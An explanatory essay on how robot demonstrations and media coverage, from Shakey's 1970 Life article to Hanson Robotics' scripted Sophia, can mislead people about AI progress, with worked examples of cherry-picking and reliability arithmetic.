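# Hype about humanoid and social robots, and how it shapes beliefs about AI progress

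## What a robot demonstration shows and what it can hide

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, usually with a head, a torso and two arms, and often legs. A social robot is designed mainly to converse with people or keep them company, and it need not look human. The public sees both mostly through demonstrations, which are live shows or videos in which a developer presents what a robot does. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, thinks even people who work in AI see robots mostly this way. As Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT, which anyone can try, so people judge it by its videos.

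Those judgements influence beliefs about AI in general, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Hype is promotion that leads people to expect more, or expect it sooner, than the evidence supports. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that he uses the word for humanoids because expectations so far exceed what researchers know robots can do. He worries that many people see how suddenly chatbots became good and expect the same of humanoids next year.

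Someone who watches a robot fumble with a jar lid may make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI as a whole is moving slowly. As Newman notes, nearly all of AI's visible recent progress has come in work done inside a computer. To avoid both mistakes, a viewer has to know what produced the robot's behaviour.

### Four ways to fold a shirt

Suppose a video shows a humanoid taking a T-shirt from a table and folding it. Four quite different arrangements could lie behind that footage.

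The simplest way to stage a demonstration is scripted playback, in which engineers fix the movements in advance and the robot repeats them. A robot folding a shirt this way will miss it if someone moves it a hand's width to the left. A social robot can play back speech the same way, with a writer supplying the lines. A scripted dance or backflip still demonstrates some ability, because the robot has to stay upright. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk with learned controllers, which developers train in simulation and then transfer to the physical machine. So a single performance can combine choreography that a person fixed months ago with balance that software computes in real time.

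In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, often with a headset and hand controllers. When a teleoperated robot folds a shirt, the operator works out which way round the shirt lies and notices when a sleeve slips. A viewer can fairly conclude that the robot's motors and hands are good enough for folding, but learns almost nothing about AI.

Teleoperation is also the usual starting point for training a robot to do a task by itself. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explained that somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings, after which the robot can do the task. The model is typically a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the first model in its Gemini Robotics series, describes how such a model takes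 in camera images and a written instruction and outputs "action chunks", which are short runs of motor commands. π0.7, a model from the American startup Physical Intelligence, computes 50 commands at a time. On most of the company's robots that is one second of movement, and the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk. The robot is fully autonomous, since it reacts to what its cameras pick up and nobody is steering. But the shirt, table and lighting in a demonstration may all closely resemble the ones in the recordings.

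A robot generalises when it succeeds with tasks, objects or places that were not part of its training. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave the example of pouring wine in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, published in June 2026. Pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than pouring one glass from one bottle, and Levine considers it harder than a backflip on stage. No single demonstration can show whether a robot can generalise in this way, but this is the ability that matters most in a household robot and the one from which a viewer could learn most about AI.

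A robot can also be partly autonomous. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes "coaching", in which a person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer") while the model works out the movements. In a silent clip, a coached robot would look just like an autonomous one, even though a person had done the planning.

Nobody seems to have properly counted how often each arrangement is behind what the public sees, but people in the industry speak openly about it. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that most robots are "pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive task sequences", though she was introducing a product meant to change that. In Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), Chris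 Matthieu of RealSense, which makes robot cameras, said much the same about the humanoids shown to the public. Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that people should treat a robot's performance with great caution unless a company or research paper explicitly states that the robot is autonomous.

### What the camera leaves out

Even when nobody is controlling a robot remotely, video is weak evidence of what the robot can do. Newman points out that the clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, that the developer may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do, and that editing may make the robot look faster and more dependable than it is. Developers can do all of this without saying anything false, and some of it is ordinary film-making.

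Choosing the best take does the most damage, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Take a robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a crew that films 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The chance of at least one success to publish is therefore

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. On average the crew would have five good takes to choose from.

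The makers of a robot that succeeds 95% of the time will also almost certainly get a good take. So a viewer who sees one clean success, and knows nothing about the discarded footage, can hardly tell this robot from the one that succeeds 5% of the time. If the viewer instead watched a single attempt that the developer had announced beforehand, a success would be 19 times as likely with the better robot (0.95 divided by 0.05). The footage could be identical in both cases, but in the second the developer had no chance to discard failed attempts. This is why Newman gives some credit to public robot competitions, where cherry-picking is harder and the audience also sees the falls.

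Sped-up footage is easier to detect, provided the developer labels it. Robots usually work slowly, partly for safety, and Patel advises checking the playback speed. A one-minute clip played at four times normal speed shows four minutes of work. Some companies disclose the speed. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) includes a video marked as playing at double speed. Without a label, fast playback hides the robot's true pace. It also makes hesitation harder to notice, and hesitation is often a sign that the robot is near the limit of what it can do.

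When a room has been arranged for a demonstration, the robot's performance may still be genuine and repeatable, but the robot may fail in a different setting. Holson, who greatly admired Physical Intelligence's results, told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make the robot fail. A viewer cannot tell whether the robot works in many kitchens or only the one shown.

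Cuts between shots matter most in long chores. Newman links to one impressive demonstration with, as he puts it, "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts". A cut can conceal a failed attempt, a long wait, or a person who stepped in and put the shirt back on the table. Suppose a chore takes 50 steps, each 99% reliable and independent of the rest. The chance of getting through all 50 without a slip is

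0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

so the robot completes the chore about 61% of the time. A crew that shoots the steps separately, by contrast, needs each one to work only once, and at 99% it will rarely need a second take. The edited film then shows a robot that never fails, while a buyer would get one that fails at roughly two chores in five.

The same calculation shows why the last stretch of reliability is so hard to achieve. To finish the 50-step chore 99% of the time, the robot would need each step to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 steps. It is easier to let the robot recover from failures. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same 99% chance of success, each step becomes 99.99% reliable and the whole chore succeeds 99.5% of the time. So a video in which a robot drops the shirt, picks it up and carries on may be better evidence of reliability than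 a flawless one. These figures assume that steps fail independently, which real steps don't. If failures cluster because one room is badly lit, for example, a robot that doesn't retry will finish more than 61% of its chores overall but very few in that room.

The simplest omission is not saying that a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small survey of ten videos from robot makers, found five with no statement about whether the robot was acting by itself. A human shape makes all these omissions worse, because people tend to assume that a robot that dances like a person also has a person's other abilities.

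Levine's remedy is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real surroundings. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University suggests that viewers ask developers whether the robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can detect its own mistake and recover without help, and how long it works before someone has to step in.

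### What robots could do in late 2026

By those standards, progress looks uneven. Robots' running has improved very quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that robots at the same event struggled to pick up beans with tweezers and open a jar. Fung's explanation is that a running track stays the same from one moment to the next, whereas a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner. He knows of no robot that reliably does all the laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

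The paid jobs that humanoid robots do reliably are simple ones. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Agility Robotics, an American company whose deployed humanoids do tasks such as moving bins.

Models that learn from human demonstrations have considerably widened the range of tasks robots can do. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using cameras but no touch or force sensing. Holson had thought several would require touch. The result is serious evidence even for people sceptical of robot videos, because an outsider chose the tasks before anyone had filmed a robot doing them.

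Published success rates are more informative than any video clip, and the developers' own figures are often the most sobering. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid, legs included, from one spoken instruction. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026), it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, tied a rubbish bag in 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. The model did far better at fine work with a simple two-fingered gripper than with a humanlike hand. Drawing on DeepMind's chart, eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with the gripper. In November DeepMind introduced a successor, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

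Measured results on generalisation fall between the marketing and the dismissals. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, says the model can complete a variety of tasks even without training on them. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review considers such systems highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had seen, and 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which its developer had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms.

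Private homes are harder. The American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robots, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56%, so the robots still failed in nearly half the trials. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in only 9%.

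π0.7's best-known feat was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but the robot needed step-by-step coaching to do it. Physical Intelligence then trained a second model on the coaching sessions, and it did about as well as the person at giving the instructions. It is also unclear whether the task was "unseen". Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to the model, and Physical Intelligence later found small amounts of relevant data that may explain the air-fryer result. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills anyway. That seems right for someone who only wants the task done, but the doubt matters a good deal to someone trying to work out how far the robot's abilities extend beyond its training.

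Robots also trail chatbots in large part because they have less training data. Language model developers could start with much of the web and a substantial fraction of all the books ever written, while robot developers have to produce much of their data by manually steering robots through demonstrations. Holson estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times more data. This bottleneck is specific to physical skills, so a clumsy robot is poor evidence that AI is progressing slowly in mathematics or programming.

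Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He has not shortened his estimate further because a working product can take many years to follow a working video. Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, thinks robots are ten years away from doing useful work in homes.

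## Shakey: a 1970 magazine article and its forecast of human-level machines

Holson and Hurst forecast when robots will be useful. A 1970 magazine article about Shakey, a robot on wheels, contained a much bolder forecast about machines with the general intelligence of a person. People still quote it as evidence that AI researchers are overconfident, although Marvin Minsky, to whom the article attributed the forecast, denied making it.

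The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed the robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972 with funding from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Nils Nilsson (2010), who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, explains that the robot got its name because it shook when it stopped abruptly.

### How Shakey worked

Shakey was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like bump sensors. Its programs ran on a large stationary computer, which exchanged commands and pictures with the cart by radio. Shakey was autonomous in that nobody steered it once an operator had typed in a task, but SRI had arranged the rooms to suit it.

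Shakey's builders called these surroundings "real, but contrived" in project reports reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). The objects were plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white. The builders chose floor tiles with no visible markings, ran a dark strip along the bottom of the pale walls and lit the room so evenly that there were almost no shadows. All of this helped the software find edges in the camera image, but it still made elementary mistakes, such as merging two walls that met at a corner into one surface. The builders judged their first step towards general vision to be "very small indeed".

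Shakey's first complete system, finished in 1969, planned by proving theorems. Nilsson (1970), in *Research on Intelligent Automata*, gave the example of pushing three boxes to one place. The program started with logical statements about where the boxes were and what a push does, then tried to prove that a situation could exist in which all three were together. A successful proof contained the list of pushes that would bring them together.

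This was slow because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. A person assumes that pushing one box leaves the others where they were, but the program had to deduce this after every push. According to Nilsson's history, a plan much longer than two or three steps used up the computer's memory.

Nilsson and Richard Fikes got around much of the difficulty with a planner called STRIPS, which assumed that nothing changes unless an action changes it. They described each action by what must be true beforehand, which facts it deletes and which it adds. Moving from A to B, for example, requires the robot to be at A, deletes that fact and adds the fact that it is at B. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. It looked for an action that would help achieve it, treated that action's requirements as new goals, and continued until the remaining requirements were already met. On a new, more powerful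 computer, a typical plan of about six actions took around two minutes.

For finding a route around obstacles, the group invented an algorithm called A\*. It gives each possible waypoint n a score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n and h(n) is the straight-line distance from n to the goal. The search always continues from the waypoint with the lowest score. Because no route can be shorter than a straight line, h(n) never overestimates the distance left, and this guarantees that the search finds the shortest route. Navigation services and video games still use versions of A\*. Someone who had judged the research by how the cart performed would have badly underrated it. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, a web page about the robot, describes it as "not a practical tool" but credits it with advances in AI techniques.

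While carrying out a plan, the 1969 robot used its camera only at the start of a journey and after an unexpected bump. In between, the computer estimated the cart's position by counting motor steps of 1/32 of an inch each, so small errors accumulated. The second version, which SRI completed in 1971, was better at recovering. For example, if a box slipped off the pushing bar, contact sensors detected this and the robot moved back into position to push again.

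The first version's most impressive task was pushing a box off a low platform. *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (1970), by the project's leader, Charles Rosen, explained that the researchers gave the program only general rules about what ramps are for. The program had to work out for itself that the robot should push the ramp to the platform, drive up it and push the box off. Rosen considered this a case of tool use, which seems fair. He also wrote, without giving a success rate, that the robot "quite often fails", because its wheels slipped, its pushes went wrong or it had the objects' positions slightly wrong.

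### The article in Life

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Brad Darrach, 1970) appeared on 20 November 1970 in Life, then one of America's best-known magazines. It opens with a demonstration of the platform task. In Darrach's account, a scientist types the order and the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopping to inspect the room behind each open door. In the fourth room it finds the platform and stares at it for about five seconds. It then fetches a ramp, notices that only one corner is touching the platform, nudges the ramp straight and pushes the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised that Shakey "is thinking the same thing I am thinking".

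SRI's robot had done the task. *1967*, a page on the robot history website Cyberneticzoo, has photographs of this dated 7 October 1969. But Darrach's details fit the technical reports badly. The scientist in his article says the robot guides itself by watching the baseboards as it rolls, but in Nilsson's 1970 report it travels without using the camera. Five seconds is also very quick, even for a shorter plan, given that the system's faster successor needed two minutes for six actions. Rosen blamed the robot's frequent failures on a lack of feedback, so the robot of that time should not have been able to correct the ramp so neatly.

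Bertram Raphael, who directed work on Shakey, later said the demonstration never happened. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his recollection, from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, that SRI was changing computers the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him".

That recollection comes from someone with a reputation to protect, but documents from 1970 support it. Raphael (1970) wrote in *Research and Applications*, a report to NASA covering October 1969 to October 1970, that the vehicle "has not been available for experimentation" because of the new computer. He finished the report in the month the article came out, so he is unlikely to have written it with this dispute in mind. The report does not date Darrach's visit, but Darrach mentions a project that Minsky began "this fall". This suggests that Darrach was still reporting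 in the autumn of 1970, when the robot was only just coming back into use. He probably did not see the corridor scene himself. He may have pieced it together from interviews and film, though this is a guess. SRI had made a 25-minute film of the first robot, and its staff showed films at 16 of the 18 presentations they listed for that year.

Darrach went further still in his claims about what Shakey could do next. With the right equipment and some basic instructions, he wrote, it could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth and decide to lay planks across crevices. In a paper written four months earlier, Rosen had listed orders that people would ideally be able to give a remote machine, including one to build a bridge across "crevice #5", but he stated that the technology of the time could not support them. It looks as though Darrach heard about SRI's hopes and left out the qualification.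 Rosen was also optimistic, and saw "no insuperable difficulties" in making such systems practical, but he distinguished what the robot did from what a later one might do.

Darrach also described Shakey hunting for a platform that somebody kept moving, though Rosen reported that the system had very little of the feedback needed to do this. Darrach made careless mistakes too, misspelling the robot's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

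Shakey did not have a human shape. Darrach thought it looked like an ice-cream van with a junk-sculpture gargoyle on top. But he described it as a person, calling it "he" and giving it a "face", a "brain" and an "ego", his name for the program that supervised the others. SRI may have contributed to this. Darrach attributes the phrase "the first electronic person" to one of its scientists and reports that the staff offhandedly called the machine "he", though Raphael's complaint about invented quotations makes both claims uncertain. In 1967 the trade magazine Electronics had described the same project as "a free-wheeling research platform", which suggests laboratory equipment rather than the mind that readers of Life would expect.

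### What SRI and its funders stood to gain or lose

SRI depended on government contracts and had courted ARPA since 1964. One contract, which ran until November 1969, was worth $492,677. In its early proposals, SRI promised work that would ultimately lead to machines able to do tasks "presently considered to require human intelligence". A proposal reproduced on the Cyberneticzoo page gives the application as automatic reconnaissance in hostile environments between 1970 and 1980. SRI therefore had a reason to sound ambitious, and its funders could use a machine that scouted without a crew.

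Yet SRI was candid with its funders. Raphael told NASA and ARPA that the first planner had been "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations". Rosen described the failures in a paper that also acknowledged ARPA's and NASA's support. A programme manager who read these reports would have had a good idea of Shakey's limits, unlike someone who had only read Life. This makes Shakey an awkward example of a developer fooling its audience, because most of the exaggeration seems to have been added after the story left the laboratory.

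The article could have helped SRI by making it famous or hurt it by raising hopes that no robot of the time could meet. Its effect on funding is hard to establish. DARPA declined to support a follow-on project, and the work on Shakey ended in 1972. Nilsson attributes this to the agency's new emphasis on applied research. His group then won DARPA money for a project with obvious military relevance, in which a computer made plans like Shakey's and a human carried them out.

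Shakey brought SRI lasting prestige. Bill Gates, then a high-school student, saw SRI's 1972 film and travelled from Seattle with Paul Allen to see the robot. SRI's web history, *Shakey the Robot*, still mentions that Life called the robot the "first electronic person", even though SRI's researchers objected to the article.

### Minsky's "three to eight years"

Right after the moon passage and a claim that Shakey's computer proves machines can think, Darrach turned to Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon afterwards have incalculable powers.

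Darrach wrote that he checked the prediction with other AI researchers, whom he did not name. Many thought the timetable a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come. He also reported, in a part of the article that is rarely quoted, that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of autonomous computers as "hoopla".

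Minsky disputed the quotation almost at once. Muehlhauser cites histories by McCorduck, who says Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Daniel Crevier, who says he vehemently denied the quotation and wrote a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up" and that he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The written denial carries more weight than the interview because it dates from the time of the article. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range is from 1981, so by the time of the interview Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he had been.

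There is some reason to think Minsky could have said the line. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, a 1993 profile, John Horgan reports that a former associate warned him about quoting Minsky's "outrageous utterances". If Minsky made the remark to provoke and Darrach took it as a sober forecast, that would explain both the quotation and the anger. Still, the only evidence for the words is Darrach's report, and he seems to have described a demonstration he did not see. The colleagues' "15 years" also comes from him. Without a tape or notes, there is not enough evidence to treat the line as Minsky's prediction.

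Many people cite the 1970 forecast. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, lists it as made in 1970, due in 1978 and wrong, and gives the Life interview as its source. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* offers a timeline of confident forecasts "from Minsky to Musk" that starts in 1970. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a systematic study of AI forecasts, cites Darrach as an example of the claim that AI is just around the corner. That accurately describes what Darrach published, but a reader could easily mistake it for the considered view of the researchers he interviewed.

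Minsky's own writing supports the charge of overconfidence without the disputed quotation. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found them divided, with 27% expecting human-level machines within 20 years and 42% expecting them to take more than 50. Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism of those years was real but that people commonly exaggerate it by relying on its most famous quotations. Minsky's 1967 prediction is a fairer example, since he never disowned it and a generation passed without the problem being substantially solved.

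## Sophia: a talking robot presented as nearly alive

Much of the exaggeration about Sophia, a talking robot with a realistic woman's face, came from its developer, Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. With Shakey, a journalist had done most of the exaggerating, and SRI's researchers complained. Hanson Robotics' founder, David Hanson, agreed on American television that Sophia was "basically alive". The company's chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, admitted that some people mistook Sophia for an AGI, but argued publicly that they could make worse mistakes.

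Hanson trained as an artist, made sculptures for Disney's theme parks, and first showed Sophia in public in March 2016. *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) is the fullest inside account of how his team prepared the robot's performances. Thomas Riccio, a theatre professor who had taught Hanson, wrote characters for the company's earlier robots and was its creative director from 2018 to early 2019. He is fond of Sophia and thinks people should judge it as art, which makes his admissions about scripting easier to believe.

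### How the robot talked

In a June 2018 post on his website, Goertzel listed three systems that the team had used to control Sophia: a script editor, a chatbot and a research program called OpenCog.

The team used the script editor, which produced plain scripted playback, for speeches and sometimes for interviews when journalists had sent their questions beforehand.

To answer a question, Sophia recorded it through microphones and sent the audio to Google's servers, which returned it as lowercase text with no punctuation. The chatbot searched this text for keywords and picked a reply from a large stock of templates that the writers had prepared. For Hanson's earlier robots, whose scripts the team reworked for Sophia, writers had also put tags such as "amused" or "yawn" into the replies to trigger facial expressions. More than 30 small motors, many attached to the inside of the face, produced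 the movements. Cameras tracked people's faces, and by 2019 the company's robots could recognise about 30 individuals and greet them by name.

Speech recognition was usually Sophia's weakest component. Audrey Brown, one of the robot's first writers, told Riccio that it worked best with American English and couldn't handle sentences with three or four clauses. In 2020 Goertzel told the interviewer Lex Fridman, in AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*, that no speech recognition software at the time could handle Hong Kong accents. He said the robot "always sounded stupid" because it was answering an incorrect transcription.

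OpenCog was Goertzel's own project, a system for reasoning and learning that he hoped would lead to AGI. He wrote in 2018 that most of Sophia's public appearances had used the script editor or the chatbot instead, and that OpenCog had become stable enough to control the robot in real time only in the previous few months. He described its role in a study where Sophia guided meditation as "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog". In a 2016 demonstration with another Hanson robot, OpenCog had worked through some simple syllogisms, using logic that Goertzel called "trivial".

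Riccio reports that the team at first scripted 90% of Sophia's events and later switched between scripts and the chatbot during an appearance. The 90% figure comes from Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief and later its chief executive. Riccio doesn't say how many events there were or when the share began to fall, so the figure is an insider's estimate, but it is consistent with what Goertzel wrote. Sophia could also take questions without a script. At a 2017 conference in Mumbai, it recited a 20-minute speech, then answered questions using the chatbot and made the audience laugh.

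### Scripts that described abilities

Sophia's prepared speeches could mislead audiences in a way that a politician's need not, because its writers often gave it lines about things it was supposedly doing by itself. For a graduation ceremony at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio wrote a conversation between Sophia and the college's president and rehearsed it with her. In one line, the robot said it had searched the web and been very impressed by the teaching staff.

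Another writer scripted Sophia's appearance at a 2017 banking seminar held by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In the script, the robot remarks that some of the guests come from large financial institutions, and the human host answers, "that is very observant and correct, Sophia". Someone in the audience would have thought they had seen a robot notice who was in the room.

The team also hid the software's failures. While the chatbot was searching for a reply, the robot made preset movements of its head, face and arms. A furrowed brow and pursed lips suggested that it was thinking. Riccio writes that the purpose was to maintain "an illusion of thinking and feeling".

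Sophia had a backstory to excuse its errors, in which it was only a few years old and "still learning". Riccio found that this made people sympathetic when the robot made mistakes. GovTech Singapore's *Soulful Robots* describes a technology event in Singapore in May 2017 where Sophia's lines included a request that people come and teach it so that it could grow. Years earlier, Riccio had used a similar trick with a robot Einstein, which apologised after a processing lapse by saying it had been thinking about black holes.

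Viewers normally learn a machine's limits from its hesitations and mistakes. Hanson's writers had made both look like signs of a mind, so an audience could watch the chatbot fail and come away more impressed. Even Goertzel, the chief scientist, told Fridman that after three or four minutes with the robot he could not always tell which of the three systems was running, although he could after half an hour. People watching a television segment had too little time to tell.

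According to the news site Quartz, experts who had read Sophia's published code thought "a chatbot with a face" was about the right description. Sophia still involved some real engineering. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Quartz that the robot's main contribution was probably getting many humanlike components to work together, though others had built better versions of each. Goertzel called it a "walking skeleton", meaning a complete system made of simple parts, connected so that the developers can improve them one by one.

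He also thought Sophia's celebrity had pulled the work away from AGI. For AGI research, he would have built a "robo toddler" that learned words from what it saw around it. Sophia instead had to talk about sport, the weather or whatever conference had hired it, without having experienced any of them.

### Television, the United Nations and Riyadh

Sophia became famous mainly through short interviews. In October 2016 it appeared on the American news programme 60 Minutes and told the presenter, Charlie Rose, that it had been waiting for him. When he questioned this, it said "Not really", but that the remark was a good pickup line. The technology discussion site Slashdot covered the interview under the headline *Talking 'Sofia' Robot Tells 60 Minutes That It's Sentient*.

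Sophia's best-known line came on the business channel CNBC, when Hanson asked whether it wanted to destroy humans and it cheerfully agreed. Riccio attributes lines of this sort to Brown and writes that they attracted media attention, as intended. But in late 2017 the World Economic Forum published *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* (Edwards, 2017) with a photo caption that presented the publicity line as the robot's own wish. According to the caption, Sophia "had previously said she wanted to kill all humans".

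Hanson's "basically alive" remark about Sophia dates from 25 April 2017. The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) reports that he said it to Jimmy Kimmel, but this looks like a mix-up with Jimmy Fallon. The CMU Robotics Institute (2017), whose robot snake appeared in the same segment, places Sophia on Fallon's Tonight Show, and *Jimmy Fallon Meets Snakebot, Sophia, and the eMotion Butterflies Robots* (Page, 2017) gives the date.

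Quartz also names Fallon and quotes the exchange. Hanson explained that Sophia used AI to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. Fallon asked, half whispering, "So she's basically alive; is that what you're saying?" Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Fallon supplied the phrase, on a comedy programme, and Hanson went along with it. This is milder than The Verge's version, in which the claim seems to be Hanson's own idea. Still, Fallon had asked whether this was what he meant, and Hanson could easily have corrected him. According to Quartz, the robot was probably running the chatbot that night, and Goertzel said of that system that "she doesn't understand everything she's saying".

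In October 2017 Sophia spoke from a script at a United Nations meeting in New York. Hanson then told UN News that robots like Sophia could help in education, factories, and search and rescue (*A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence*, 2017). Education was at least related to what Sophia did, but search and rescue was a long way off because it requires a machine that can move over rubble. Riccio himself writes that humanoids from Boston Dynamics and other laboratories were far ahead of Sophia in moving around and sensing their surroundings.

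Two weeks later, on 25 October, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia a citizen. In *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, Korosec (2017) reported for Fortune that no other country had given a robot "the same status reserved for humans". The World asked Hanson Robotics what rights the robot now had, but received no answer before publishing *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017). Riccio writes that the Saudis never defined the citizenship and that it had no legal force.

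The company told Quartz that the citizen was the "holistic entity and concept of Sophia" rather than any particular machine or piece of code, and that an identical second robot would have no separate identity. This position was convenient because, Riccio writes, four or five Sophias were travelling the world at the same time before the pandemic.

Riccio says the announcement caught Hanson Robotics off guard. The women on the writing team objected strongly and wanted the company to return the citizenship, but it did not. Riccio connects the decision with the prospect of investment, because on the same day the Saudi government announced Neom, a planned $500 billion development where it expected robots to outnumber people.

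The company was already making good money from Sophia's fame. It charged $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial, while each robot cost about $200,000 to $250,000 to build. Leaving aside staff and travel, a new Sophia paid for itself after four to nine appearances, or roughly one commercial. Riccio recalls that the writers had two jobs that often conflicted: developing a thoughtful character and writing event scripts fast enough to keep the money coming in.

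### Goertzel's defence

Goertzel gave his fullest justification to The Verge in November 2017, two weeks after the Saudi announcement. Unusually, he conceded the main charge. He said it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia had AGI, but argued that the misunderstanding had benefits.

One reason was commercial. Big technology companies attracted most of the talent and interest in AI, and Sophia brought a small company attention that led to funding. "What does a startup get out of having massive international publicity?" he asked, and said the answer was obvious. Riccio's figures suggest that he was right. The commercial benefit explains why the company presented Sophia as it did, but it doesn't show that the audience was better off.

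He also argued that nobody would follow a description of how his logic engine pruned its chains of inference, but that people who saw a smiling robot face got the feeling that AGI "may indeed be nearby and viable". But the face was separate from the logic engine. Hanson could have produced much the same feeling by having the same face play recorded speech, so the feeling was not evidence of whether AGI was near.

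Goertzel's third argument was that believing AGI is already here "is a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there", since he expected human-level AI in five to ten years. For most of his career, he said, people had thought it was hopeless, and now half the public thought it had already arrived (he cited no survey).

Measuring error only in years makes this argument succeed too easily. Even if AGI were a thousand years away, someone who thinks it is already here would be wrong by a thousand years, while someone who thinks it will never come would be wrong by an infinite number.

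It is more sensible to treat "never" as "not for a very long time", say H years. The sceptic is then wrong by the gap between H and T, and the believer is closer to the truth only if

T < H/2.

A sceptic might expect AGI in 50 years. If it takes five to ten years, as Goertzel predicted, the believer is wrong by five to ten years and the sceptic by 40 to 45. If it takes 40 years, the believer is wrong by 40 and the sceptic by only 10. So the argument works only if AGI is fairly near, and Sophia's audience had no way to judge that from the robot.

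Goertzel's forecast covers November 2022 to November 2027, so it could still prove correct. AI has improved so quickly since 2017 that his forecast looks much more reasonable now than it did to many of his critics, and a forecast of "never" looks much less reasonable. But the progress came largely from neural language models, and Sophia's templates were no evidence that it was coming. By 2020 Goertzel was comparing Sophia's chatbot with one from Facebook based on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Facebook's bot produced more varied and fluent sentences but rambled, whereas Sophia's stayed on topic for longer. Someone who concluded from the robot's face that AGI was near may turn out to be right about the date, but the face was not good evidence for it.

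Counting years also ignores how people act on the belief. For example, a care home manager might have to decide whether to leave a confused patient alone with a talking robot. A manager who thinks AGI has arrived might do so, and the patient could come to harm, whereas one who thinks it will never arrive would choose a human carer, which was the right decision in 2017.

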